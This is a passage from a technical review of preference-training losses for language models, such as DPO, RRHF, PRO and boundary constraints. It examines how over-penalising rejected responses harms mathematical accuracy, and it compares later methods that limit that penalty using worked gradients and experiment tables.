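which is exactly the opposite of the coefficient on the rejected score. With the rejected score at −0.70, the loss would then lower the correct solution with a coefficient of 0.259, when the derivation has it raising that solution with a coefficient of 0.741. If there are several correct solutions, the unwanted downward push falls on the least likely of them.

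On a single pair, passing the gradient through $T$ also makes the loss depend only on the margin, $s^+ - s^-$. The two exponentials add up to $2e^{-b}\cosh(s^+ - s^- - b)$, where $\cosh$ is the hyperbolic cosine, a symmetric U-shaped function with its minimum at zero, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $b$. Like IPO, it would have a finite target for the margin but nothing to stop both scores from falling together. Holding $T$ constant avoids this, because the loss then keeps raising the preferred score even when the rejected one is below the boundary.

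Wang and colleagues mark the rejected score as detached in their first constraint, but their formula for the second does not mark $T$ as detached. Standard software passes gradients through every term unless the code detaches it, so a programmer who copies the formula gets a different update from the one in the derivation.

### Ranked lists

In a ranked list, a response in the middle is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. For every pair in which response $i$ ranks above response $j$, Wang and colleagues add the same two exponentials:

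$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RBC}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{i \succ j}\big(e^{s_j - s_i} + e^{\,2 s_j^{\min} - 2b - s_i - s_j}\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_j^{\min}$ is the lowest score among the responses ranked above $j$, so each response has its own boundary. If the top two responses score −0.40 and −0.50 and $b$ is 0.15, the boundary is −0.55 for the second response and −0.65 for the third.

The detached constraint also has two extended versions. One detaches the lower-ranked score in every pair. The other detaches only the scores of the lowest-ranked responses in the list, on the theory that these would keep the scores above them from falling. The table shows the net push on each of three responses with equal scores, with the threshold in the boundary constraint treated as constant.

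| Version | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Every rejected score detached | +0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Only the lowest-ranked detached | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary constraint, $b = 0.15$ | +0.32 | +0.12 | −0.08 |

Detaching every rejected score prevents the loss from directly lowering any response's score. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is a weakness for ranked lists, because the loss can only separate responses by raising some scores more than others. The boundary constraint still lowers the worst response's score, but much more gently than the unconstrained loss.

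Detaching only the lowest-ranked response looks adequate with three responses but not with eight. If eight responses have equal scores, the unconstrained loss pushes down the last four in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Detaching the last response removes its share, but the other three still receive more than half of the original downward push.

The theory behind this version is partly right, because the comparison with the eighth response pushes the seventh back up more strongly as its score falls. But this push balances the downward one only after the score has dropped a long way. If the other seven scores stay level, the seventh response settles about 0.9 below them, with a perplexity nearly two and a half times as high. With the boundary constraint, it would settle only about 0.05 below. In the experiments, detaching only the lowest-ranked responses left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning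 alone.

### Changing the size of the push or its direction

DPO, RRHF and PRO can weaken the downward push on a rejected response, but Wang and colleagues stress that the boundary constraint can also reverse it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push by multiplying the rejected response's gradient by a factor that shrinks as the response becomes unlikely. Reversing the push gives the score a level at which to settle, while weakening it only slows the fall, though that may be enough in a short training run.

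The detached constraint only partly fits this division. It never reverses the push on the rejected score, and in that sense it is the extreme case of weakening that push, with the weight reduced to zero. But unlike a smaller $\beta$ in DPO or a smaller weight on RRHF's hinge, it leaves the push on the preferred response at full strength.

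## What did the experiments with and without these constraints find?

Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison in 2023 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They took 1,000 training questions and generated eight solutions to each. ChatGPT rated every solution from 1 to 10, with instructions to deduct a point for each wrong step, and the solutions were ranked by the average of three ratings. The researchers checked 20 examples by hand and found that the ratings agreed well with human judgement.

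They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Llama 2 on this data. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions alone. A second method, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, adds the best generated solutions to the supervised training data and ignores the rest. The other three methods were RRHF, PRO and their own loss with the boundary constraint. The table shows the percentage of 919 test problems that each model solved, averaged over three runs.

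| Method | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.82 | 24.12 | 24.08 | 30.28 | 24.83 |
| RRHF | 7.51 | 9.92 | 9.21 | 13.35 | 10.00 |
| PRO | 18.73 | 20.34 | 21.40 | 23.55 | 21.00 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 25.09 | 28.21 | 28.25 | 34.53 | 29.02 |
| Boundary constraint | 26.08 | 28.97 | 29.05 | 35.48 | 29.90 |

RRHF cut accuracy by more than half on every model. PRO reduced it less, by between 2 and 7 points, with the largest loss on the strongest model. The boundary constraint raised accuracy by about 5 points on each model. All the scores are low partly because the lists cover so few questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the full set of 7,473 training questions brought Llama 7B to 36.48 per cent.

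PRO did poorly in these experiments, although Song and colleagues had reported that it outperformed earlier methods and gave answers comparable to ChatGPT's. They were training models to hold conversations. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, so damage that hardly matters in conversation might matter more here. Song and colleagues' own results also showed signs of damage. Wang and colleagues point out that ranking losses often raised the reward in those results but lowered BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

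### The same losses with a constraint added

To test whether the downward push was responsible, Wang and colleagues added the detached constraint to RRHF and PRO on Llama 7B. They also ran their own loss with the boundary constraint and with no constraint. For each training question, they sampled three new correct solutions and three new wrong ones. They ranked these by average score per token to measure ranking accuracy, and also measured the average perplexity of the correct solutions.

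| Ranking loss | Constraint | Test problems solved (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) | Perplexity of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20.82 | 68.72 | 1.60 |
| RRHF | none | 7.51 | 87.44 | 1.80 |
| RRHF | detached | 25.53 | 79.89 | 1.35 |
| PRO | none | 18.73 | 86.58 | 2.34 |
| PRO | detached | 25.82 | 80.34 | 1.45 |
| Contrastive | none | 7.03 | 88.89 | 7.81 |
| Contrastive | boundary | 26.08 | 81.36 | 1.37 |

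The unconstrained contrastive loss produced the best ranking accuracy in the table and the fewest solved problems. All three unconstrained models ranked solutions better than all three constrained ones, but solved fewer problems than the baseline, which had no ranking loss. The same researchers had earlier found that fine-tuned models which ranked better also solved more problems. That correlation evidently doesn't hold when models are trained directly on ranking. The constrained models, however, improved on the baseline in both ranking and problem-solving.

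The unconstrained losses made correct solutions less likely too, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 1.60 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.63, and a perplexity of 7.81 to 0.13. With a constraint, correct solutions became more likely than under supervised fine-tuning alone.

However, perplexity is a poor guide to how bad the damage was. The RRHF model had a lower perplexity on correct solutions than the PRO model (1.80 compared with 2.34), yet it solved fewer than half as many problems. This may be because perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token of a correct solution from the correct text before it. When the model writes its own solution, it has to continue from any early mistake it makes.

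Wang and colleagues print one example of damaged output, an answer to the problem about Kate's crayon muffins. The model trained with the boundary constraint reaches the right answer of $36 in three steps. The model trained without it starts with a wrong calculation and then repeats fragments about "1.50" and "24 pieces" until the text ends. This resembles the loops that Ren found in models trained with DPO. It is unclear from one example how often this happened, or how much of the fall to 7.03 per cent came from repetition rather than ordinary mistakes.

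### Pushing down more gently

Wang and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty on rejected responses would make a constraint unnecessary by multiplying RRHF's ranking loss by a smaller weight. Llama 7B's accuracy rose from 7.51 per cent at a weight of 1 to 11.79 at 0.5, 15.05 at 0.3 and 18.75 at 0.1. Even at 0.1, accuracy was 2 points below that of supervised fine-tuning.

Removing PRO's reward-dependent temperatures lowered accuracy from 18.73 to 7.18 per cent, about as low as with RRHF. With the detached constraint in place, removing the temperatures lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. The temperatures therefore seem to help mainly by softening the downward push on rejected responses, which the constraint already removes.

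With the contrastive loss, detaching only the lowest-ranked solutions gave an accuracy of 12.57 per cent, compared with 25.68 per cent for detaching the lower-ranked solution in every pair. Evidently, the solutions in the middle of the list also had to be protected from being over-penalised.

The final test moved the boundary by varying $b$ from −0.8 to 0.8, and accuracy first rose and then fell. A negative $b$ places the boundary above the worst correct solution, so the loss can make a wrong solution more likely than a correct one. A large $b$ lets the likelihood of a wrong solution fall far before the constraint starts to raise it again. At $b = 0.8$, a wrong solution on the boundary has 2.2 times the perplexity of the worst correct one. The decline in accuracy at high values is good evidence of over-penalisation, because these runs all had a constraint and differed only in how far it let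 the likelihood of wrong solutions fall.

### How much of the gain needs rejected solutions?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which never uses rejected solutions, raised average accuracy on the ranked data by 4.2 points, most of the 5.1-point gain from the boundary constraint. The 0.9-point difference equals about eight of the 919 test problems. The boundary constraint scored higher on all four models, but all four were tested on the same problems, and on Llama 7B the standard deviation between runs was about a point for both methods.

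The difference was even smaller when the training data only labelled solutions as correct or wrong. For these experiments, Wang and colleagues used 5,000 algebra problems from AQUA-RAT, 7,598 commonsense questions from ECQA and the full GSM8K training set. The table averages their results over the four models and three datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.0 |
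| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 51.0 |
| Detached constraint | 51.3 |
| Boundary constraint | 51.2 |

The similar results are unsurprising for the detached constraint, because it amounts to training on the model's own correct solutions with varying weights. The boundary constraint lowers the scores of some wrong solutions, but this brought no clear benefit. Each constraint beat the other in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

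Extra correct solutions could also explain the results of two further experiments, neither of which included rejection-sampling fine-tuning for comparison. In the first, accuracy kept rising as the researchers sampled more solutions per question, up to 64. In the second, they trained a Llama 7B model on all three datasets together and tested it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that was not part of its training. The model scored 37.5 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, 39.3 with the detached constraint and 38.9 with the boundary constraint.

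Results on more recent models are mixed. *RIFT* (2026) compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning with DPO on three small models, using average accuracy across seven mathematical benchmarks.

| Model | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.4 | 41.6 |

DPO scored about 5 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning on two of the models. On the DeepSeek model, it did so because rejection-sampling fine-tuning lowered accuracy while DPO left it roughly unchanged. So training only on good solutions is not always safer than DPO, and a model can keep its mathematical accuracy under a loss that sets no lower limit on the scores of rejected responses.

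### Other possible causes of the damage

The weight of the ranking loss may confound the RRHF results. RRHF sums a hinge loss over every pair of solutions, and eight solutions make 28 pairs. Even at a weight of 0.1, ten wrongly ordered pairs have as much total effect as one pair at full weight. Accuracy was still rising as Wang and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.1, the smallest value they tried. A weight of 0.01 might have matched or even beaten supervised fine-tuning without any constraint.

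The number of pairs can't explain all the damage, because the contrastive loss did slightly more than RRHF. The logarithm in the contrastive loss keeps the weights of all the pairs for one question from adding up to more than one, however many there are. The detached constraint worked by removing only the downward pushes, which also suggests that they are the cause. It is still unclear whether they must be removed or reversed, or whether a small enough weight would do.

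Wang and colleagues trained at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which may have worsened the fall in rejected scores, since a high rate lets them fall further in the same number of steps. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, forty times lower, for DPO and other preference losses, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the models and methods differ. Wang and colleagues do not report testing lower rates.

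The ranked lists could also have contributed to the damage, because the lower-rated response in a pair may be correct. If ChatGPT's three ratings average 9.7 for one correct solution and 9.3 for another, an unconstrained loss lowers the model's score for the second in that comparison, even though the difference may be noise. Some of the damage may therefore come from penalising correct solutions, and not only the sound steps in wrong ones. Running the unconstrained loss on the data labelled only as correct or wrong would have helped to separate these two causes, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

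They did not run DPO either, because no official code was available for its ranked-list version. They argue against DPO from its gradient, which they write with per-token averages where the original loss uses sums. The closest result is the 7.18 per cent for PRO without temperatures, whose loss has the same form as DPO's list loss with $\beta = 1$ but uses averaged scores and no reference model. Both differences change how strongly the loss pushes and for how long, so the result doesn't show how DPO would perform.

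The evidence is also narrow, because the comparisons with and without a constraint all used one 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 questions and one kind of problem. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources for larger models. They also describe the need to tune $b$ as a limitation, since tuning requires validation data and extra training runs.

### Tests by other researchers

There appears to be no published replication of the GSM8K comparison, and no published test of either constraint on a current frontier model. Another team did see RRHF damage mathematical ability. In *Olapa-MCoT*, a 2023 project on Chinese mathematical reasoning, the model answered some questions correctly before RRHF training and incorrectly afterwards. The paper attributes this to losses that work on individual tokens and ignore whether the reasoning as a whole is correct. To fix it, the team rewarded similarity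 in meaning to a reference solution and did not constrain rejected scores.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) seem to have run the only independent test of both constraints, in *Knowledgeable Preference Alignment for LLMs in Domain-specific Question Answering*. They trained a model called Atom to answer customers' questions about cloud computing products and, separately, questions about urology. Each question had two ranked lists of four answers, each starting with a reference answer. In one list, the other answers came from ChatGPT, ChatGLM-6B and Vicuna-7B, in that order. The other list ranked answers by how relevant the background information in the prompt was.

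The table gives two measures of how closely the trained model's answers match the wording of the reference answers. Higher scores mean closer matches. KnowPAT is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Cloud, ROUGE-L | Cloud, METEOR | Urology, ROUGE-L | Urology, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.61 | 15.99 | 7.17 | 21.26 |
| RRHF | 12.29 | 12.62 | 5.92 | 21.66 |
| PRO | 16.85 | 19.17 | 9.98 | 22.38 |
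| DPO | 17.38 | 18.81 | 9.66 | 22.43 |
| Detached constraint | 14.15 | 16.31 | 5.08 | 20.02 |
| Boundary constraint | 17.76 | 19.48 | 7.31 | 23.30 |
| KnowPAT | 19.62 | 22.42 | 10.46 | 24.48 |

The boundary constraint beat supervised fine-tuning on all eight of the study's wording measures for both datasets. But so did DPO and PRO, which set no lower limit on the scores of rejected responses, and the boundary constraint was not consistently better than either. RRHF again made results worse on the cloud questions. The detached constraint did worse than supervised fine-tuning on every urology measure and on five of the eight cloud measures.

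The detached constraint's poor results may come from its known weakness on ranked lists, where it can raise the scores of middle-ranked answers but not lower them. On such lists, the model would learn to imitate ChatGLM's answers because they rank above Vicuna's. On mathematics problems with only two labels, the detached constraint raises the scores of only those solutions that reached the right answer.

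Zhang and colleagues, who developed KnowPAT, take nearly the opposite view from Wang and colleagues. They criticise RRHF's hinge for stopping once a pair is in the right order, and designed their loss to keep lowering the scores of worse answers. KnowPAT was the best method on 15 of the 16 measures. Its loss does still limit the penalty. Before weighting, the downward push on a rejected answer in each comparison is $\sigma(s^-)$, where $s^-$ is its average per-token score. The push is 0.27 at a score of −1 and 0.05 at −3, so it fades as the answer becomes unlikely, whatever the preferred answer's score.

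The weight on KnowPAT's ranking loss may also have been small. A copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, includes a training command for the urology data that sets the weight to 0.01. That is a tenth of the smallest weight Wang and colleagues tried with RRHF. If the competing methods had similarly small weights, this could explain why DPO and PRO did no visible damage. The measures also give higher scores for moving the model away from the wording of other chatbots, and a closer match in wording does not necessarily mean a more accurate answer.

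The closest recent test, by Afanasyev and Iov, used a different floor, a penalty that applies when tokens of the rejected response become very unlikely. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On Gemma3-4B, removing this penalty lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.15 to 5.74. The Arena-Hard score fell from 13.1 to 12.1, which is within the margin of error. Removing the supervised term on the preferred response lowered the scores further, to 5.21 on MT-Bench and 11.1 on Arena-Hard.

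Those figures come from single runs, and the benefit depended on the exact value of the penalty's exponent, which controls how sharply the penalty rises and is 2.5 by default. When Afanasyev and Iov changed the exponent to 2 or 3, the MT-Bench scores were 5.76 and 5.66, about the same as with no penalty. The gain at 2.5 could therefore be partly chance. Their loss also stops widening the margin once the margin reaches a fixed size, so even the version without the penalty limited how far it pushed rejected responses down relative to preferred ones.

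## How do later methods limit the penalty on rejected responses?

The boundary constraint raises a rejected response's score again once it has fallen far enough. Most later methods are milder. They limit how much a falling rejected score can reduce the loss, weaken the downward push as the response becomes less likely, or weaken it more for some tokens than for others. A few set a level at which the score can settle. Nearly all of them modify DPO, so $d(y)$ again stands for the change in a response's summed score relative to the reference model.

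### Capping the gain from suppression

Cho and colleagues change one term in DPO's loss. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's current probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Written in terms of $d$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,d(y^+) - \log\big(\lambda e^{d(y^-)} + 1 - \lambda\big)\big]\Big)$$

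As the rejected response becomes very unlikely, $e^{d(y^-)}$ approaches zero and the second term approaches $\log(1-\lambda)$. Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most $\beta\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ to the scaled margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the values in the main experiments, this limit is 0.069, enough to lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.659. Under DPO, a 10-nat fall in the rejected score lowers the loss to 0.313, and further falls keep lowering it. Neither loss similarly limits the gain from the preferred response, so under Bounded-DPO nearly all the improvement has to come from raising the preferred response's score.

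The downward push on the rejected response's summed score is DPO's push, evaluated at the new margin, times an extra factor:

$$\frac{\lambda e^{d(y^-)}}{\lambda e^{d(y^-)} + 1 - \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after a fall of 1 nat and 0.05 after a fall of 3. After a fall of 10 nats, the push is about 12,000 times weaker than DPO's. The mixture therefore works by weakening the push on the log-probability as the log-probability falls, rather than by bounding the derivative with respect to the probability, which is the mechanism Cho and colleagues intended.

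The cap also gives the preferred response a floor. If a pair's loss is no higher than at the start of training, the expression in square brackets is at least zero, so

$$d(y^+) \ \ge\ \log\big(\lambda e^{d(y^-)} + 1 - \lambda\big) \ \ge\ \log(1-\lambda)$$

This means that $\pi_\theta(y^+) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred response can lose at most half its probability, or 0.69 nats of log-probability. The same condition under DPO only requires $d(y^+) \ge d(y^-)$, which can hold even if both scores collapse. The proof covers a single pair whose loss never rises. In ordinary training, the loss on some pairs can rise while the average loss falls, and this bound doesn't apply to those pairs.

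Bounded-DPO limits the rejected response's influence on training, but the response's score can still fall without limit. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of one and the rejected response zero. The method also measures the fall from the reference probability, so at the first step a rejected response that was already very unlikely gets the same half-strength downward push as any other. Pushing down such unlikely responses causes the squeezing effect.

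Cho and colleagues compared DPO with Bounded-DPO by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. DPO made both responses less likely, while Bounded-DPO made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Bounded-DPO also kept the model closer to the reference, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 177, compared with 372 for DPO.

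They then trained models for one to three epochs and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and on GSM8K.

| Model and test | DPO | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.25 | 27.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.73 | 74.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.45 | 29.95 |

The gains are consistent but small. With each model, Bounded-DPO succeeded on 14 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than DPO did on the strictest measure, which requires following every instruction in a prompt exactly. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported each method's results with its best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ they tried, so the result doesn't depend on tuning it precisely, although they compared those values on the same two benchmarks.

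### Fading the push

MinorDPO, a 2024 method by Shiming Xie and colleagues, has a simpler rule. It replaces $d(y^-)$ in DPO's loss with $\max(0, d(y^-))$, so the loss stops directly lowering a rejected response's probability whenever that probability is below its value under the reference model. Every response starts training at its reference probability, so the loss can lower a rejected response's probability only after something else has raised it, such as an update that favours a similar preferred response. MinorDPO is therefore close to the detached constraint, but adds a ceiling at the reference probability. When Cho and colleagues tested it on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 26.05 on IFEval, between DPO and Bounded-DPO.

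*Gradient-Gated DPO* fades the push according to how unlikely the response is now, whatever its reference probability. It multiplies the rejected term by a gate $g$ between zero and one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y^+) - g\,d(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,q - \tau\,]\big)$$

Here $q$ is a typical token probability in the rejected response, $\tau$ is the value at which the gate is half open, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it closes. The gate is detached, so training cannot directly change the gate to lower the loss.

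In one version, $q$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is one divided by the perplexity. With the default $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$, the gate is 0.99 at a perplexity of 5, 0.50 at 10 and 0.08 at 20. In the other version, $q$ is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005. This version can detect a few very unlikely tokens that an average would miss, but it still weakens the penalty on the whole response.

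Neither gate can close completely, because $q$ cannot go below zero. The gate's lowest value is $\sigma(-\alpha\tau)$, which is 0.7 per cent for the first version and 44 per cent for the second.

A response can also become much less likely without closing the first gate. If the average score of a 100-token response drops from −1.0 to −1.3, the response becomes ten trillion times less likely, but its perplexity is only 3.7 and the gate is still fully open.

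A gate value near zero can weaken the downward push less than it suggests. Because the gate is inside the sigmoid, it also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps both pushes from fading. If the rejected score has fallen by 30 nats and the preferred score hasn't changed, DPO's sigmoid factor is 0.047. With a gate of 0.075, the factor is 0.44. The downward push is then $0.075 \times 0.44 = 0.033$ times $\beta$, only 30 per cent weaker than DPO's. If the gate is at the second version's minimum of 0.44, the downward push is about twice DPO's.

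The gate therefore mainly changes the balance between the two pushes. In the example with a gate of 0.075, the upward push on the preferred response is nine times stronger than under DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* presents this as a second benefit, alongside the weaker push on the rejected response. The formula for gradient entanglement shows why the balance matters. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the cosine between them is 0.8, a gate of $g$ changes the preferred score in proportion to $4 - 4.8g$ and the rejected score in proportion to $4.8 - 9g$. The preferred response gains probability when $g$ is below 0.83, and the rejected response also gains when $g$ is below 0.53.

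The main experiment trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Its baselines included Cal-DPO, a 2024 loss that adds two squared penalties to DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, one penalty pulls the preferred response's score towards 5 nats above its reference value, and the other pulls the rejected response's score towards 5 nats below its reference value. The table shows the change in summed score, in nats, and its "unrelated text" includes answers to other questions and scrambled sentences.

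| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated text | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate on the mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate on the 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

DPO produced the largest margin and lowered the scores of unrelated text more than those of rejected responses. Gating prevented most of this drop, but so did the finite targets in IPO and Cal-DPO. IPO reached the same margin as the first gate while lowering the preferred response's score by less than 1 nat. Cal-DPO raised that score almost as much as the gates did.

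Two other remedies barely helped. The preferred response's score still fell by 10.60 nats with DPO-Shift, which scales the rejected term by the same factor for every pair. It fell by 12.20 nats with training on both responses before DPO, as Ren and Sutherland had suggested.

Across four models and two datasets, gating always raised the preferred responses' scores. However, plain DPO had lowered LLaMA-7B's preferred score little, if at all, with changes of −0.06 nats on Anthropic-HH and +1.13 on UltraFeedback. The size of the effect on Pythia-410M is uncertain. In an appendix run with the same training budget, DPO lowered the preferred score by 4.84 nats instead of 11.90, and the first gate raised it by 3.50 instead of 1.17.

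The evidence on answer quality is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from the gated and ungated versions of two models on 30 prompts, choosing the answer closer in meaning to a reference. The gated models won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of the time in all 32 comparisons. But with only 30 prompts, a win rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, and the comparisons aren't independent because they reused the same prompts.

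Both kinds of model also often repeated themselves. Asked to describe the sea, a DPO model wrote "flat" more than 50 times. The judge still preferred this answer to the gated model's, which was about photographing a piece of paper.

### A gate for vision-language models

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* had introduced a very similar gate in October 2025, although *Gradient-Gated DPO* presents its own as the first of its kind. The earlier method, Cooling-Weighted DPO, multiplies the rejected term by

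$$w = \sigma\Big(\frac{s_\theta(y^-) - \ell}{h}\Big)$$

where $s_\theta(y^-)$ is the average score per token, $\ell$ is the level at which the weight is one half, and $h$ sets how gradual the change is. This weight depends on a log-probability, which can fall without limit, so it can get as close to zero as needed. It falls faster than $d(y^-)$ grows, so the push on a rejected response really does die away.

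The method was tested on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than those in the other studies. The table shows averages over five runs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human captions of the same image, while MMMU and MMBench measure accuracy on questions about images.

| Method | COCO captions, CIDEr | MMMU (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
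| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Cooling-Weighted DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

These figures are for the whole training recipe, which also includes a different supervised stage and rejected responses drawn mainly from the model itself. The paper reports that most of the gain comes from the cooling weight, based on ablations that remove one component at a time.

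The description of the supervised stage doesn't match its formula. According to the text, this stage keeps rejected responses from losing too much probability. But the formula adds a penalty when their negative log-likelihood is below a threshold, which happens when they are too likely. The penalty therefore limits how likely they can become and doesn't stop them from losing probability.

### Setting a level

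The gates only slow the fall in a rejected response's score, whereas Cal-DPO's penalty raises the score again once it is more than 5 nats below the reference score. For a 100-token response, that threshold is an average of only 0.05 nats per token below the reference.

SLIME, the method of Afanasyev and Iov, sets a floor for individual tokens and uses no reference model. For a rejected response, it adds the penalty

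$$\frac{\lambda_l}{|y^-|}\sum_t \Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}) - \delta\big)\Big]^{p}, \qquad \text{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$$

Softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0, u)$. The defaults are $\lambda_l = 0.1$, $\delta = 1.25$ and $p = 2.5$, so the penalty is small for likely tokens and grows quickly as a token's probability falls below about 0.29.

A separate term pushes the two average scores apart until the margin reaches 1.5, then stops. A supervised term raises the preferred response throughout.

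The score at which the rejected response settles depends on both responses. If the preferred response's average score stays at −1.0 and every token in the rejected response has the same probability, the downward push from the margin term and the upward push from the floor balance when that probability is about 9 per cent. The rejected response's average score is then about 1.4 below the preferred one's. SLIME therefore allows a much wider gap than Wang and colleagues' boundary, which was usually only 0.15 below the worst preferred response.

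The floor can protect mistakes. If both responses have the same average score, the margin term pushes the rejected one down strongly, but any of its tokens with a probability below about 1.6 per cent still gets a net push upwards. Such a token may be a correct but unusual word, but it may also be the wrong number in a calculation, which is the most important token to make less likely.

Afanasyev and Iov compared SLIME with DPO on UltraFeedback, starting each model from a version they had fine-tuned themselves.

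| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME did better on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard, the error ranges overlap in every case, and DPO scored higher with Llama. The Qwen model had scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before any of this training, so SLIME only restored the points lost during supervised fine-tuning.

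The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the floor, because SLIME differs from DPO in its supervised term, its finite margin and its lack of a reference model. The separate Gemma3-4B test without the floor is better evidence, but its result depended heavily on the exponent $p$.

C2-DPO, a 2025 method, instead constrains the combined probability of the two responses. It comes with a proof that both tend to lose probability under objectives like DPO's. If the preferred response starts at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, and their sum must stay at 0.5, the preferred response must gain whatever the rejected one loses. But a constraint on the sum mostly protects the more likely response. If the preferred response has a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the rejected one $10^{-40}$, the rejected one's probability can fall towards zero with almost no effect on the sum.

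### Penalising some tokens less

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each token in a rejected response its own weight, to protect the correct steps in a wrong solution. It estimates how much penalising a token would interfere with learning the preferred response, and weakens the penalty where the interference is greatest.

For each rejected token $t$, they compute $g_t^-$, the gradient of its log-probability. They then take its inner product with two other gradients: that of the paired preferred response, and the average over all preferred responses in the dataset. A large positive value means that lowering the token would also undo part of what the model should learn. With $a_t$ as the larger of the two inner products, the weight is

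$$w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{a_t}{\max_{t'}|a_{t'}|}\Big)$$

The weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\, d_t$ then replaces $d(y^-)$ in DPO's loss. Here $d_t$ is the change in token $t$'s log-probability relative to the reference model.

Suppose a rejected response has three tokens whose inner products with the preferred response's gradient are 4, 1 and −2, and that gradient has a squared length of 2. This example ignores the average over the dataset. Under DPO the inner products add up to 3, so the preferred score changes in proportion to $2 - 3 = -1$ and falls. The formula gives the tokens weights of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.62, which reduce the sum to 0.27, so the preferred score rises in proportion to 1.73. Giving all three tokens the average weight of 0.44 would reduce the sum only to 1.33, and the preferred score would rise less than half as much.

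The weights are less selective than Dutulescu and colleagues suggest. The fraction inside the sigmoid is always between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. They say that tokens which conflict with the preferred response get weights close to 1 and so keep most of DPO's penalty, but no weight can be that high. The most heavily penalised token in a response has at most 2.7 times the weight of the least penalised one. The weights also stay fixed during training, even when a rejected response becomes very unlikely.

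Other methods use different ways to choose which tokens to penalise. AAO, described by Dutulescu and colleagues, compares the input embeddings of the tokens in the two responses and weakens the penalty on close matches. Those embeddings ignore context, so a wrong number counts as a match if the same number appears anywhere in the preferred response. Step-DPO compares a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct steps, so it doesn't penalise the shared steps, but a person or a strong model has to find the first mistake.

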